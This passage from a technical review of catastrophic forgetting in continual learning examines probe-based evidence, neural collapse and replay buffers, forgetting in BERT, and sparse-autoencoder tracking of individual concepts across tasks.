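But preventing forgetting doesn't guarantee better features. PackNet reserves separate weights for each task and so forgets nothing, but it gained only 19.5 points on the unseen task, less than ordinary training did. Hess and colleagues think its features were too specific to each task to help with others.

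Forgetting also accounts for only part of the accuracy gap between training on data in sequence and training on it together. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, divided CIFAR-100 at random into four parts, each with the same mixture of classes. After training on the parts in turn, a network reached a probe accuracy of 64.6%, and an ensemble of its saved copies reached 70.4%. A network that trained at each stage on all the data so far reached 74.3%. Forgetting thus accounts for about 6 of the 10 points between the first network and the last. The researchers attribute the other 4 to features that a network learns only when it trains on the data together. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the total gap was 4.5 points, and forgetting accounted for about half of it.

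### The case that representations keep improving

Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, had concluded more optimistically that representations did not seem to undergo catastrophic forgetting, and that learning good representations and forgetting old tasks were largely separate issues. They argued that retesting old tasks would not separate the quality of the features from the forgetting of those tasks, so they fine-tuned the network on a sample from a task outside the training sequence and tested it on other examples from that task. On three image datasets, divided into 8 or 20 tasks, the network's score on this test kept improving as it learned more tasks.

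Hess and colleagues saw the same upward trend on their own unseen task, while the network was losing nearly everything that individual tasks had added. An average over new tasks can rise as long as the network learns more useful features than it loses. The average doesn't show how much faster it would have risen without the losses, which the ensemble was used to measure.

Zhang and colleagues' second argument, which is harder to answer, is that common methods against forgetting greatly improved output accuracy on old tasks but did little for new ones. If forgetting were holding the representation back, reducing it should have helped with new tasks too. One possible answer is that these methods also make the network learn less from each task. In the experiments by Hess and colleagues, a probe fitted immediately after each task averaged 86.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 81.5% with replay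 of 20 images per class, and 79.2% with a penalty on changing important weights. Neither replay nor the penalty clearly improved accuracy on the unseen task. Learning without Forgetting lowered the average only to 85.2%, and it raised the gain on the unseen task from 24.9 to 32.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues also found direct evidence that forgetting slows learning. They built artificial tasks that alternated between two sets of simple features. The network's first-layer weights moved towards a set of features when the current task used it and away when the next task did not. The weights' similarity to the true features levelled off at around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers gave each unit a gate that could switch it off during a task and protect it from change, the similarity came close to 1.

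On the real datasets, the unprotected network fell further behind a network trained on all tasks together as the number of tasks grew. After 10 to 20 tasks, the gates closed between a third and a half of that gap. The two groups' findings therefore agree more than their conclusions do. Features for new tasks still improve, but more slowly because the network keeps losing what it has learned.

### What a refitted probe can show

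A probe's accuracy depends on the network, the probe and the data used to fit it. An untrained baseline, like the one Ramasesh and colleagues used, can do surprisingly well. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), a linear classifier on a fixed random transformation of the pixels beat the best continually trained networks on standard benchmarks. The data arrived one example at a time, which gives networks little opportunity to learn good features.

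The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Trivedi and Melwani reported that their probe kept 76% of its accuracy (46.8% out of 61.6%). If a probe on their untrained network had scored 40% (an invented figure), the network would have gained 21.6 points from training on the task and then lost 14.8 of them, or 69%. Even the remaining 31% could be an overestimate, because only an exclusion baseline would remove what the other nine tasks contributed.

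A probe may also learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

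| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the small neural network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. This supports the use of linear probes, although they can memorise a good deal too. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

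*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but criticises the control task for hardly resembling real language. The task gives a word the same label in every sentence, whereas "love", for example, can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

This kind of memorisation is less of a concern in the image experiments, because the test images don't appear in the probe's training data, whereas the same words recur in training and test sentences. It may still matter for one result from Kozal and colleagues, who tested probes on training images that networks usually classify correctly only if they have trained on those particular images. Probes on networks that had trained only on other tasks classified many of these images correctly, but the probes had probably trained on the same images and may have memorised some of them.

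The labelled old data that refitting requires can also make methods look more alike. *Improving Representational Continuity via Continued Pretraining* (2023) found that popular methods for reducing forgetting lost most of their advantage when every method could use a small share of the data for tuning at test time.

Finally, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, warns that a probe may rely on something correlated with the property of interest, or on information that later layers don't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but those activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations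 for the same parts did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar mismatch within a single set of activations. The researchers broke the activations down into features and ranked them in two ways: by their weight in a probe, and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Disabling features that ranked high on both changed the model's answer much more often than disabling the same number of features that ranked high only on probe weight.

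When a network has forgotten a task, a high refitted-probe score therefore shows only that someone with labelled examples could fit a good classifier to its activations. The network may not have kept a working procedure that only needs reconnecting.

### Which earlier claims hold up

In the image experiments, accuracy on the old task falls much further when measured from the network's own outputs than from refitted probes. Someone who still has labelled data from the old task can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by fitting a new readout, whether the useful features came from that task or from later ones.

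The evidence that knowledge specific to the old task survives is much weaker. Davari and colleagues wrote in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that representations often undergo "minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information". The exclusion baseline contradicts this for longer sequences of tasks, where almost no task-specific knowledge remained. The two-task CIFAR-10 experiments are harder to judge because they measured forgetting only on the first task, where relative forgetting tends to be lowest, and after only one further task. They also lacked a network trained on the second task alone, which would show how much of the final probe accuracy depended on the first.

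Upper layers seem to lose the most. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) trained a network on 50 tasks and compared probes for the first task at nine layers. The drop in accuracy was proportional to the size of a layer's activations, which grew steadily with depth. But these are absolute drops, so they don't show that lower layers retain a larger share of what a task taught. Lower layers may learn little that is specific to any one task, and their general features remain useful for almost any photograph.

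It is also unclear whether wider networks forget less, because the evidence from Davari and colleagues has two possible explanations. A wider network might retain more of the first task, or it might learn more from the later tasks that is also useful for the first. Training a wide and a narrow network on only the later tasks would distinguish between these.

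## Why a few stored examples save the features but not the classifier

If a network loses accuracy mainly because its readout no longer fits its activations, replay should help keep the two aligned. Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data, so training corrects the readout when it gets an old example wrong. But the readout needs many more stored examples than the backbone does.

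### How the old activations move

In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the lost accuracy comes from misalignment. They trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes, with a separate readout for each task. Output accuracy fell rapidly, while refitted probes lost much less accuracy, so misalignment accounted for most of the drop.

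They looked for the rotation, shift and uniform scaling that best mapped the new activations for old images back onto the earlier ones. This correction closed about half of the gap between the old readout and a refitted probe. The other half came from changes in the shape of the representation, which no rotation, shift or uniform scaling can undo.

Anthes and colleagues also found that probe accuracy on a task jumped when the network trained on that task and stayed higher than before that training through several later tasks. But Hess and colleagues and Kozal and colleagues found that almost all of the gain soon disappeared. Anthes and colleagues used a smaller network and trained it first on CIFAR-10, and either might explain the difference. Some of the apparent retention may also come from training on later tasks, which their experiment could not rule out because it had no exclusion baseline.

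### Forgetting at different buffer sizes

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the replay buffer, which is the set of stored old examples. They call performance forgetting "shallow" and representation forgetting "deep". Their experiments covered four combinations of images and network, each with ten tasks:

| Images | Network | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Random |
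| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | Random |
| CUB-200, 200 bird species | ResNet-50 | Pretrained on ImageNet |

The buffers held from none to all of the old data, with sizes such as 1%, 5% and 10%. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a 1% buffer holds five images of each class and a 5% buffer holds 25.

Small buffers prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting fell slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting even with minimal replay. In class-incremental testing, a single probe covered all the classes, so its task was no easier than the output layer's, whereas in Trivedi and Melwani's experiment it almost certainly was.

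The paper gives exact figures for a variant of the CIFAR-100 experiment with four tasks of 25 classes and a 5% buffer. An extra layer compressed the activations to ten dimensions to imitate language models, which have far more possible answers than activations. The table shows the accuracy lost in percentage points. In domain-incremental testing, every task reuses the same labels, so a label stands for a different kind of image in each task.

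| Test | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.27 | 26.15 | 26.12 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.38 | 35.07 | 11.31 |
| Task-incremental | 18.45 | 14.89 | 3.56 |

The features degraded considerably here, with the probe losing 26 points in the class-incremental test despite the replay. This may be partly because ten dimensions are very few for 100 classes.

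The gap nearly disappears when each task has its own readout, so it is mainly a problem for networks whose tasks share one. Earlier results from Davari and colleagues fit this. In their ten-task experiment with separate readouts, replaying 20 images per class prevented about two thirds of the first task's accuracy loss at both the output and the probe, with both losses measured from the network's original output accuracy.

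### Neural collapse

Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the asymmetry with neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network has fitted its training examples. The activations for each class gather around their mean until they hardly vary. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. The readout's weights for each class come to point the same way as that class's mean.

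With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), and the means span K − 1 dimensions. The paper calls this span the active subspace. For ten classes it has only nine dimensions, although the last layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 activations.

The researchers confirmed that collapse also occurs when a network learns tasks in sequence. With replay and a shared readout, old and new classes form one regular arrangement. When each task has its own readout, its classes form a separate arrangement with no fixed position relative to the others. In both cases, the pattern holds for the images the network is currently training on, including those in the buffer. Forgetting occurs on the old images outside the buffer, which the network no longer trains on.

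### Where the old classes go without replay

After collapse, the readout's weights lie entirely within the active subspace. Moving an activation at right angles to this subspace changes neither the output nor the training error, so gradient descent does not change the perpendicular part of the activation. Only weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, still affects it.

Lanzillotta and colleagues assume that forgotten classes behave like classes the network has never learned, whose average activation has no component in the active subspace. Their measurements on CIFAR-100 support this. Soon after each change of task, the component of the old class means in the new active subspace fell to almost zero, as low as for classes not yet trained on. The old class means then differ only in directions perpendicular to that subspace. A refitted probe can use these directions,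 but the network's readout gives them no weight.

If collapse begins at step t₀, the learning rate is η and the weight decay is λ, the mean of an old class at step t is

μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) × μ⊥(t₀)

where μ⊥(t₀) is the perpendicular part of the mean at step t₀. To measure how separable two classes are, the paper uses a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂)

The numerator is the squared distance between the class means, and the denominator is the total variance of the two classes. Weight decay shrinks the distance towards zero. The variance stays above zero because individual old images still vary within the active subspace, even though their average there is zero. The ratio therefore goes to zero if training continues long enough.

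This would take a long time with the paper's own settings. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0001, so the distance shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step, or about 14% over the roughly 15,600 steps of a task. The slow decay is consistent with probes still detecting the old classes after a new task, but the experiments are far too short to reach the limit that the theorem describes.

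### What replay guarantees

With replay, some old images stay in the training data and keep a place in the active subspace. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the activations of an old class as a mixture. A fraction π behaves like collapsed training data, and the rest behaves like data from an unfamiliar class. They assume that π rises steadily from 0 with no buffer to 1 with all the old data. The signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to

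(r²β + s) / (r²δ + β + s), with r = π / (1 − π)

Here β is the squared length of the class means, δ is the variation left within the collapsed classes, and s is the squared perpendicular signal remaining after weight decay. As training continues, δ and s go to zero, which leaves r²β/β, or r². If π is above zero, so is r², and the old classes remain at least partly separable.

A buffer that raises π only slightly above zero satisfies this guarantee but leaves a nearly useless probe. Suppose the ratio equals r² exactly, the two classes are equally common, and their activations follow bell curves of equal width along a single dimension. The best linear probe is then right 57% of the time for π = 0.2, 76% for π = 0.5 and 99.8% for π = 0.8.

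The theory also doesn't determine how fast π grows with the buffer, so the claim that a small buffer is enough depends on the experiments. The paper describes the measured trend inconsistently. In one place it reports that the benefit grows at an increasing rate with buffer size for shared readouts and at a decreasing rate for separate ones, and in another it reports the reverse.

### Why the readout still gets the boundaries wrong

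A readout trained on a few stored images can classify all of them correctly and still fail on other images of the same classes. Suppose the stored images of two classes have collapsed to the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The classes' other images centre on (0.3, 0.5) and (−0.3, −0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The readout assigns an image to the first class if x₁ + kx₂ is above zero, where x₁ and x₂ are the image's coordinates and k is a weight learned in training.

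| k | Accuracy on stored images | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0 | 100% | 84% |
| −1 | 100% | 26% |

The second coordinate predicts the class better, but it is zero for every stored image, so the buffer contains no information about k. Fitting a probe to all the old images would easily give a good value of k.

The example has both faults that Lanzillotta and colleagues found in small buffers. First, the stored images have inflated means, which lie further from the centre than the means of all the old images. Second, the stored images vary in too few directions, so their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together, lacks full rank. Five images of a class can vary in at most four directions, however many activations the layer has. Small buffers make this worse because the network fits them more tightly, which removes much of the variation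 the images would otherwise show.

The researchers tested how these faults affect accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with linear discriminant analysis, which builds a classifier from the mean of each class and one shared covariance matrix. Accuracy dropped sharply when they kept the true means but treated all directions as equally variable. It dropped further when they replaced the true means with the buffer's means. When both the means and the covariance came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own readout.

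This limits what someone can recover with only a replay buffer. The refitted probes that scored well were trained on the full old dataset. Refitting a readout on the buffer repeats the original problem, because the network has trained on those images and their activations are no longer typical of their classes. Old examples that the network never replays should give a less biased fit, though a small set would still leave many directions poorly measured.

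Storing more images helps only slowly, because the typical error of a mean estimated from independent samples falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many images. Lanzillotta and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb, since the stored images are no longer fully independent samples once the network has trained on them. They suggest correcting the distorted means and covariances directly instead of enlarging the buffer, but did not test a method for doing so.

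### Where the assumptions fail

The proof requires training to continue until collapse, with a small learning rate and equal shares of every task in each batch. Equal shares matter most when tasks share a readout. If old classes make up too little of the training data, their readout weights become nearly identical, and the network can no longer distinguish those classes at the output. The experiments avoided this by drawing equally from all tasks, however small the buffer was.

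The proof also assumes that activations are proportional to the weights, which is generally not true of deep networks. It covers only the end of training, not the first steps on a new task, when much of the forgetting probably begins.

Stopping the growth of class means hardly changed forgetting or accuracy, although the theory implies that longer means worsen forgetting by increasing the scatter of old images in the active subspace. The means grew from task to task when each task added output units, apparently because the new units started with smaller weights than the old ones. Matching the new weights to the old ones in size stopped this growth.

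*Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows that replaying old examples sometimes makes forgetting worse. This also counts against the assumption that more replay steadily improves the representation, with π always rising as the buffer grows. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that separability stays above zero in the limit.

The gap seems to depend less on the exact geometry. In the experiment with ten-dimensional activations, the class means did not form a regular arrangement, yet the output still lost much more accuracy than the probe.

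### BERT on a sequence of text tasks

Language researchers had already encountered a similar puzzle. In 2019, Cyprien de Masson d'Autume and colleagues reported that BERT, an early language model from Google, could score almost zero on its first text classification task after learning others. But replaying 100 old examples after every 10,000 new ones prevented much of the loss. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, noted that 100 examples make up only four training steps, which seems too few to relearn a task from scratch.

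In one experiment, BERT was trained on five datasets in turn, in four different orders and without replay. The datasets covered news topics, encyclopedia categories, question topics, and star ratings from two review sites. All 33 classes shared one readout. The average accuracy of refitted probes was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all the datasets together. Each probe chose only among its own task's classes, so part of its advantage over the shared readout came from an easier test.

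Tao and colleagues also fitted probes to the original BERT and trained separate copies of it on each task. From their results we can estimate relative forgetting, the share of each task's benefit that later training removed:

| Task | Later tasks | Probe on original BERT | BERT trained on this task only | Probe after the sequence | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia categories | 4 | 86.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 2% |
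| News topics | 4 | 80.0% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 25% |
| Question topics | 3 | 51.2% | 75.1% | 64.4% | 45% |

These losses are much smaller than those Hess and colleagues found in image networks, but the comparison is loose because the BERT experiment had no exclusion baseline. Model size also mattered, and the smallest version of BERT lost everything that training on the encyclopedia categories had added.

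Tao and colleagues distinguish forgetting within a task from forgetting between tasks. Without replay, the activations for old texts rotated into the region occupied by the newest task, so the shared readout assigned them to new classes. The classes within each old task stayed separate, so a probe for that task still worked.

The evidence for the overlap between tasks includes two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. To test whether the order within a task survived, the researchers trained BERT on news topics and then on 30,000 product reviews. They compared each news text's angle from the centre of its class with the angles of the texts that were its nearest neighbours before the training on reviews. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, depending on the class and the number of neighbours. This is only indirect evidence that texts stayed near their neighbours, because two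 texts can lie at the same angle on opposite sides of the centre.

A separate experiment on question answering shows that misalignment doesn't require competition between old and new classes. All the tasks used the same readout to mark where an answer starts and ends in a passage. Scores on old tasks fell, though not to zero, and refitting the readout raised them considerably.

Replay changed the probe results only a little, since the probes had lost little without it. It mainly separated the tasks again. When the researchers replayed news texts during training on reviews, the activations for the news classes turned back towards the readout's weights for those classes, while the activations for the reviews turned slightly away from the review weights. The readout's weights themselves barely moved. The effect weakened with each round of replay.

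Sparse replay may have worked better at BERT's output than in the image networks because BERT's buffers held more examples per class. Each text task had 115,000 training examples, so even a 1% buffer held almost 290 texts for each of the four news topics, compared with five images per class on CIFAR-100. BERT also replayed its stored texts rarely, whereas the image networks trained on their stored images in every batch. BERT so had less chance to fit the stored examples so closely that they no longer resembled the rest of their class.

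## Following individual concepts through training

Tao and colleagues found that old classes of text stayed separate inside BERT even as their activations rotated towards the newest task. But tracking whole classes can miss changes in the smaller patterns a network uses to recognise them. A network may recognise a dog by combining patterns such as fur, ears or a grassy background, and further training could destroy some of these and move others. Two papers from 2026 tracked such patterns individually. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Katarzyna Filus and colleagues concluded that most of the patterns that seemed to disappear had only moved. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Sergi Masip and colleagues concluded that the patterns in their network had mostly faded.

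### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations rarely correspond to a recognisable pattern. Networks seem to store more patterns than they have activations, by giving each pattern its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate the patterns again. It turns the activations a into a list of numbers f, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

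f = g(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b until â is close to a. The function g sets most latents to zero for each input. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent. If a latent is above zero mainly for pictures of penguins, researchers treat it as the network's penguin concept.

Filus and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which keeps only the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs. With 16 images per batch and an average of ten latents per image, it keeps the 160 largest, so a complicated image can use more latents than a plain one. The autoencoder had twice as many latents as the layer had activations.

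Many latents had a clear theme, such as penguins or brown, furry objects. Others were mixtures, like one that responded to both cats and cars. The reconstructions captured more than 60% of the variance in the activations, so the analysis may miss a sizeable part of the representation. The paper calls the latents "concept proxies" for reasons like this.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

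After a network had finished training on the old task, Filus and colleagues trained an autoencoder on its activations for the old training images. They also fitted two linear probes for the old classes, one on the activations and one on the autoencoder's latents. They then held the autoencoder and both probes fixed while the network trained on new tasks.

Afterwards they ran the old test images through the changed network and applied the frozen autoencoder and probes twice. The first time they used the new activations as they were. The second time they first passed them through a linear map:

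T(h) = Wh + b

They chose W and b to minimise the average, over the old training images x, of

‖W h_new(x) + b − h_old(x)‖²

where h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the activations for the same image before and after the later training. The map is thus the best linear guess at what the old network would have produced.

In the two-dimensional example from the start of this report, such a map can undo a 90-degree rotation of the two classes with W and a shift of (−3, 0) with b. It can't undo a complete merge of the classes, because the new activations then contain no information about the class. The best guess for every image is the overall average, so the frozen probe stays at chance.

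Suppose the classes merge only partly, so that their means end up at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.1. The map then multiplies the first coordinate by 5, which puts the means at 0.5 and −0.5, half as far out as they were originally. Least squares always shrinks its predictions in this way when the signal is noisy. The frozen probe is right 84% of the time, which is as good as any classifier could be, but a test that required activations to return to their original strength could still count the pattern as missing.

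Passing activations through the map and then through an old probe is equivalent to using a different linear probe on the new activations. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, give the short proof. If h_old = A h_new, and w holds the old probe's weights, then

wᵀ h_old = wᵀ A h_new = (Aᵀw)ᵀ h_new

The old classes are therefore separable along the direction Aᵀw in the new network. Gu and colleagues used this idea during training, by penalising a network when no linear map could turn its new activations into the old ones. Filus and colleagues used the idea only to measure what ordinary methods had preserved.

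The equation also means that the mapped probe cannot beat the best refitted probe. But the mapping adds a test of whether the entire old arrangement can be rebuilt, including patterns that no class label describes.

### Five outcomes for a concept

A latent counts as an active concept if, on at least 5% of the images, its value exceeds its average on the old training data. Filus and colleagues sorted the concepts that were active after the old task into the following groups.

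| Outcome | What happens after later training |
|---|---|
| Retained | Still active when the autoencoder reads the new activations directly |
| Seemingly deleted | No longer active when the autoencoder reads the new activations directly |
| Recovered | Seemingly deleted, but active again after the linear map |
| Decodable | Inactive even after the map, but a new linear classifier on the new activations predicts it with an F1 score above 0 |
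| Lost | Inactive even after the map, and the new classifier has an F1 score of exactly 0 |

For the last two outcomes, the classifier predicts for which images the latent was above zero in the old network. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of the truly positive images that it finds.

### Results for four training methods

The networks were ResNet-18s, and all tests were task-incremental. Filus and colleagues compared plain training with Learning without Forgetting and two other methods that limit forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Dark Experience Replay (DER++) replays stored images and trains the network to match both their labels and its own earlier outputs for them. The table gives output accuracy for CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes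 each, where guessing scores 20%.

| Method | Old task before | Old task after | Change in points | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.30% | 66.94% | −26.36 | 96.36% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 72.34% | 46.08% | −26.26 | 88.96% |
| DER++ | 93.42% | 85.58% | −7.84 | 96.48% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91.36% | 90.82% | −0.54 | 95.32% |

The frozen probes showed the same ranking. Without the linear map, they lost the most accuracy under plain training and EWC, where the most concepts also seemed to be deleted. The map restored most of the probes' accuracy, but restored it fully only under Learning without Forgetting. The probes on latents also recovered, so the mapped activations still fitted the old autoencoder's set of patterns. On a similar pair of 20-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, the map reduced the share of deleted concepts under Learning without Forgetting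 almost to zero.

This is a larger recovery than Anthes and colleagues got from rotation, shift and uniform scaling alone. A general linear map can also stretch some directions more than others. A three-layer nonlinear network usually did slightly worse than the linear map, and at best it recovered one to three more concepts.

On ten successive Tiny ImageNet tasks, the accuracy of the frozen probes without the map dropped quickly under plain training and EWC and levelled off slightly above zero, below the 5% expected from guessing. The map recovered much of the lost accuracy at every stage. Accuracy with the map stayed nearly constant under Learning without Forgetting but declined under the other methods as tasks accumulated. Under plain training and DER++, the concepts themselves also became harder to predict from the new activations.

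Good output accuracy did not guarantee well-preserved concepts. Output accuracy fell by only 8 points under DER++, compared with 26 under EWC, but the deleted concepts were harder to decode under DER++. Filus and colleagues conclude that DER++ preserves knowledge more at the output and EWC more in the internal organisation. However, other training settings must also have differed, because the EWC network scored 21 points lower on the first task than the plainly trained one, and EWC cannot affect that task, when there are no earlier weights to protect. Those settings could also explain why the EWC network's concepts stayed decodable.

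Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found a similar mismatch between changes in output and changes in activations on a sequence of ImageNet tasks. With replay, accuracy on the first task stayed high while the activations for its images moved further away with every new task, especially in later layers. Penalising this movement kept the activations in place without reducing accuracy on the first task, but the network learned new tasks less well. Their version of EWC used such a strong penalty that it almost froze the representation. But frozen probes failed badly under EWC in the experiments by Filus and colleagues, so knowing which method was used is not enough to predict how far activations will move.

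### How strict the test for "lost" was

No concept met the criterion for "lost", but the criterion is extremely hard to meet because F1 is zero only if the classifier identifies none of the positive images. Suppose a latent was above zero on 5% of the images and the classifier labeled each image positive or negative at random, with equal probability. It would find about half of the positive images, and about 5% of its positive labels would be right, so its F1 would be about 0.09. The concept would count as decodable although the classifier had learned nothing. Filus and colleagues also gave the rare positive images more weight when they fitted the classifiers, which makes positive labels more common. They acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean a concept is only marginally recoverable.

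Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and on negative images, is more informative because guessing always scores 0.5. One recovered concept, for bison and green plants, had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.80. The mixed concept for cats and cars stayed inactive after the map and reached only 0.75 and 0.28. Its balanced accuracy is well above guessing, but its low F1 means that using this latent to detect its pattern would produce mostly false alarms or misses. Scores varied widely under plain training and DER++ and less under the other two methods.

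A more basic problem is that the paper has no control using a network that had never trained on the old task. Its shuffled baseline only tests whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another more than random images do. The missing control matters because probes can do well even on a network that never learned the task, as Yong and colleagues and Hess and colleagues found.

The same objection applies to the linear map, perhaps more than it seems to. Fitting the map doesn't require class labels, but the old activations can serve the same purpose. After neural collapse, a map that predicts an image's old activations has in effect learned to predict its class, and general features from the second task could be enough for that. To check, one could fit the same map from a network trained only on the second task. Any accuracy that map restored would not be evidence that anything had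 survived from the first task.

The drop in recovery over ten tasks is therefore easier to interpret than the recovery itself. The old images and target activations were the same at every stage, so the drop means that a linear map could recover less information about the old arrangement from the later networks.

### Fitting the map without old images

The map also requires the old images and either the old network or its stored activations for them. Someone who had these and the labels could simply refit a probe. Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, removed the need for old images. They kept only the average activations of each old class. After each new task, they ran the new task's images through the network's previous and current versions and fitted a linear map from the earlier activations to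 the later ones. They then applied this map to the old class averages and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average.

With Learning without Forgetting on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the correction raised final accuracy across all classes from 40.5% to 45.4%. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 51.4%. With a pretrained vision transformer, plain training on car models, and a small nonlinear network as the map, it rose from 53.4% to 62.9%. Recomputing the averages from all the old images gave still higher accuracy. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the new images, which may not show how the regions around the old classes have moved.

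These gains are direct evidence that part of the movement is shared between old and new inputs. The map could not have produced them by relearning the old classes from labels or old activations, since neither was available for individual images. But the averages come from the old network, and they help only if the new network still separates the classes, for whatever reason.

### Whether the latents are real concepts

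Calling a latent a concept assumes that the autoencoder found directions the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns they fixed at random. These did about as well as fully trained autoencoders on three common tests (random score first): 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders can produce surprisingly interpretable latents even from transformers with random weights. A latent that responds to a coherent set of penguin pictures is therefore weak evidence that the network has a penguin direction.

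Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) followed up *Lost or Hidden?*, which two of them co-wrote, with a more practical test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained an autoencoder on stored images after each task. For each image, they found which small changes in the activations would alter the latents most, and they penalised later movement in those directions. If the latents capture what matters to the network, protecting these directions should work better than protecting others. The table shows class-incremental accuracy for a pretrained vision transformer with four ways of choosing the directions.

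| Protected directions | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.68% | 61.11% | 71.69% |
| Largest variance in the activations | 71.64% | 61.37% | 74.98% |
| Strongest in the readout's weights | 67.27% | 56.69% | 77.34% |
| From the autoencoder | 72.55% | 61.44% | 76.08% |

The autoencoder's directions were useful, but on ImageNet-R any advantage over random directions was within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the readout's own weights gave better directions than the autoencoder. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the full method reached 28.5%, compared with 36.3% for DER++.

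These problems make a latent's return weaker evidence that the network kept the concept. They don't undermine the results for class probes on the raw activations, which don't involve an autoencoder.

### Rotation and scaling of feature vectors

Masip and colleagues started from a theory of what can happen to a pattern. They assume that a layer's activations are a sum of feature vectors:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

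Here φ₁ is the vector for the first feature and f₁(x) is how strongly that feature is present in input x. Further training can rotate a feature vector or change its length. Either can cause a readout with fixed weights to misread the feature, which is readout misalignment. Either can also reduce the feature's allocated capacity, which measures how much of its direction it has to itself:

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

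The sum runs over all features, including feature i. Two features are enough to show how it behaves.

| Feature vectors | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, both of length 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perpendicular, feature 1 shrunk to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 degrees apart, both of length 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 degrees apart, feature 1 shrunk to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Masip and colleagues call the shrinking of a feature's vector "fading". Fading reduces the feature's capacity only if the feature overlaps with another or its vector shrinks to zero. Later layers cannot restore lost capacity, but as long as a feature keeps its full capacity, a new readout can restore whatever the old one lost.

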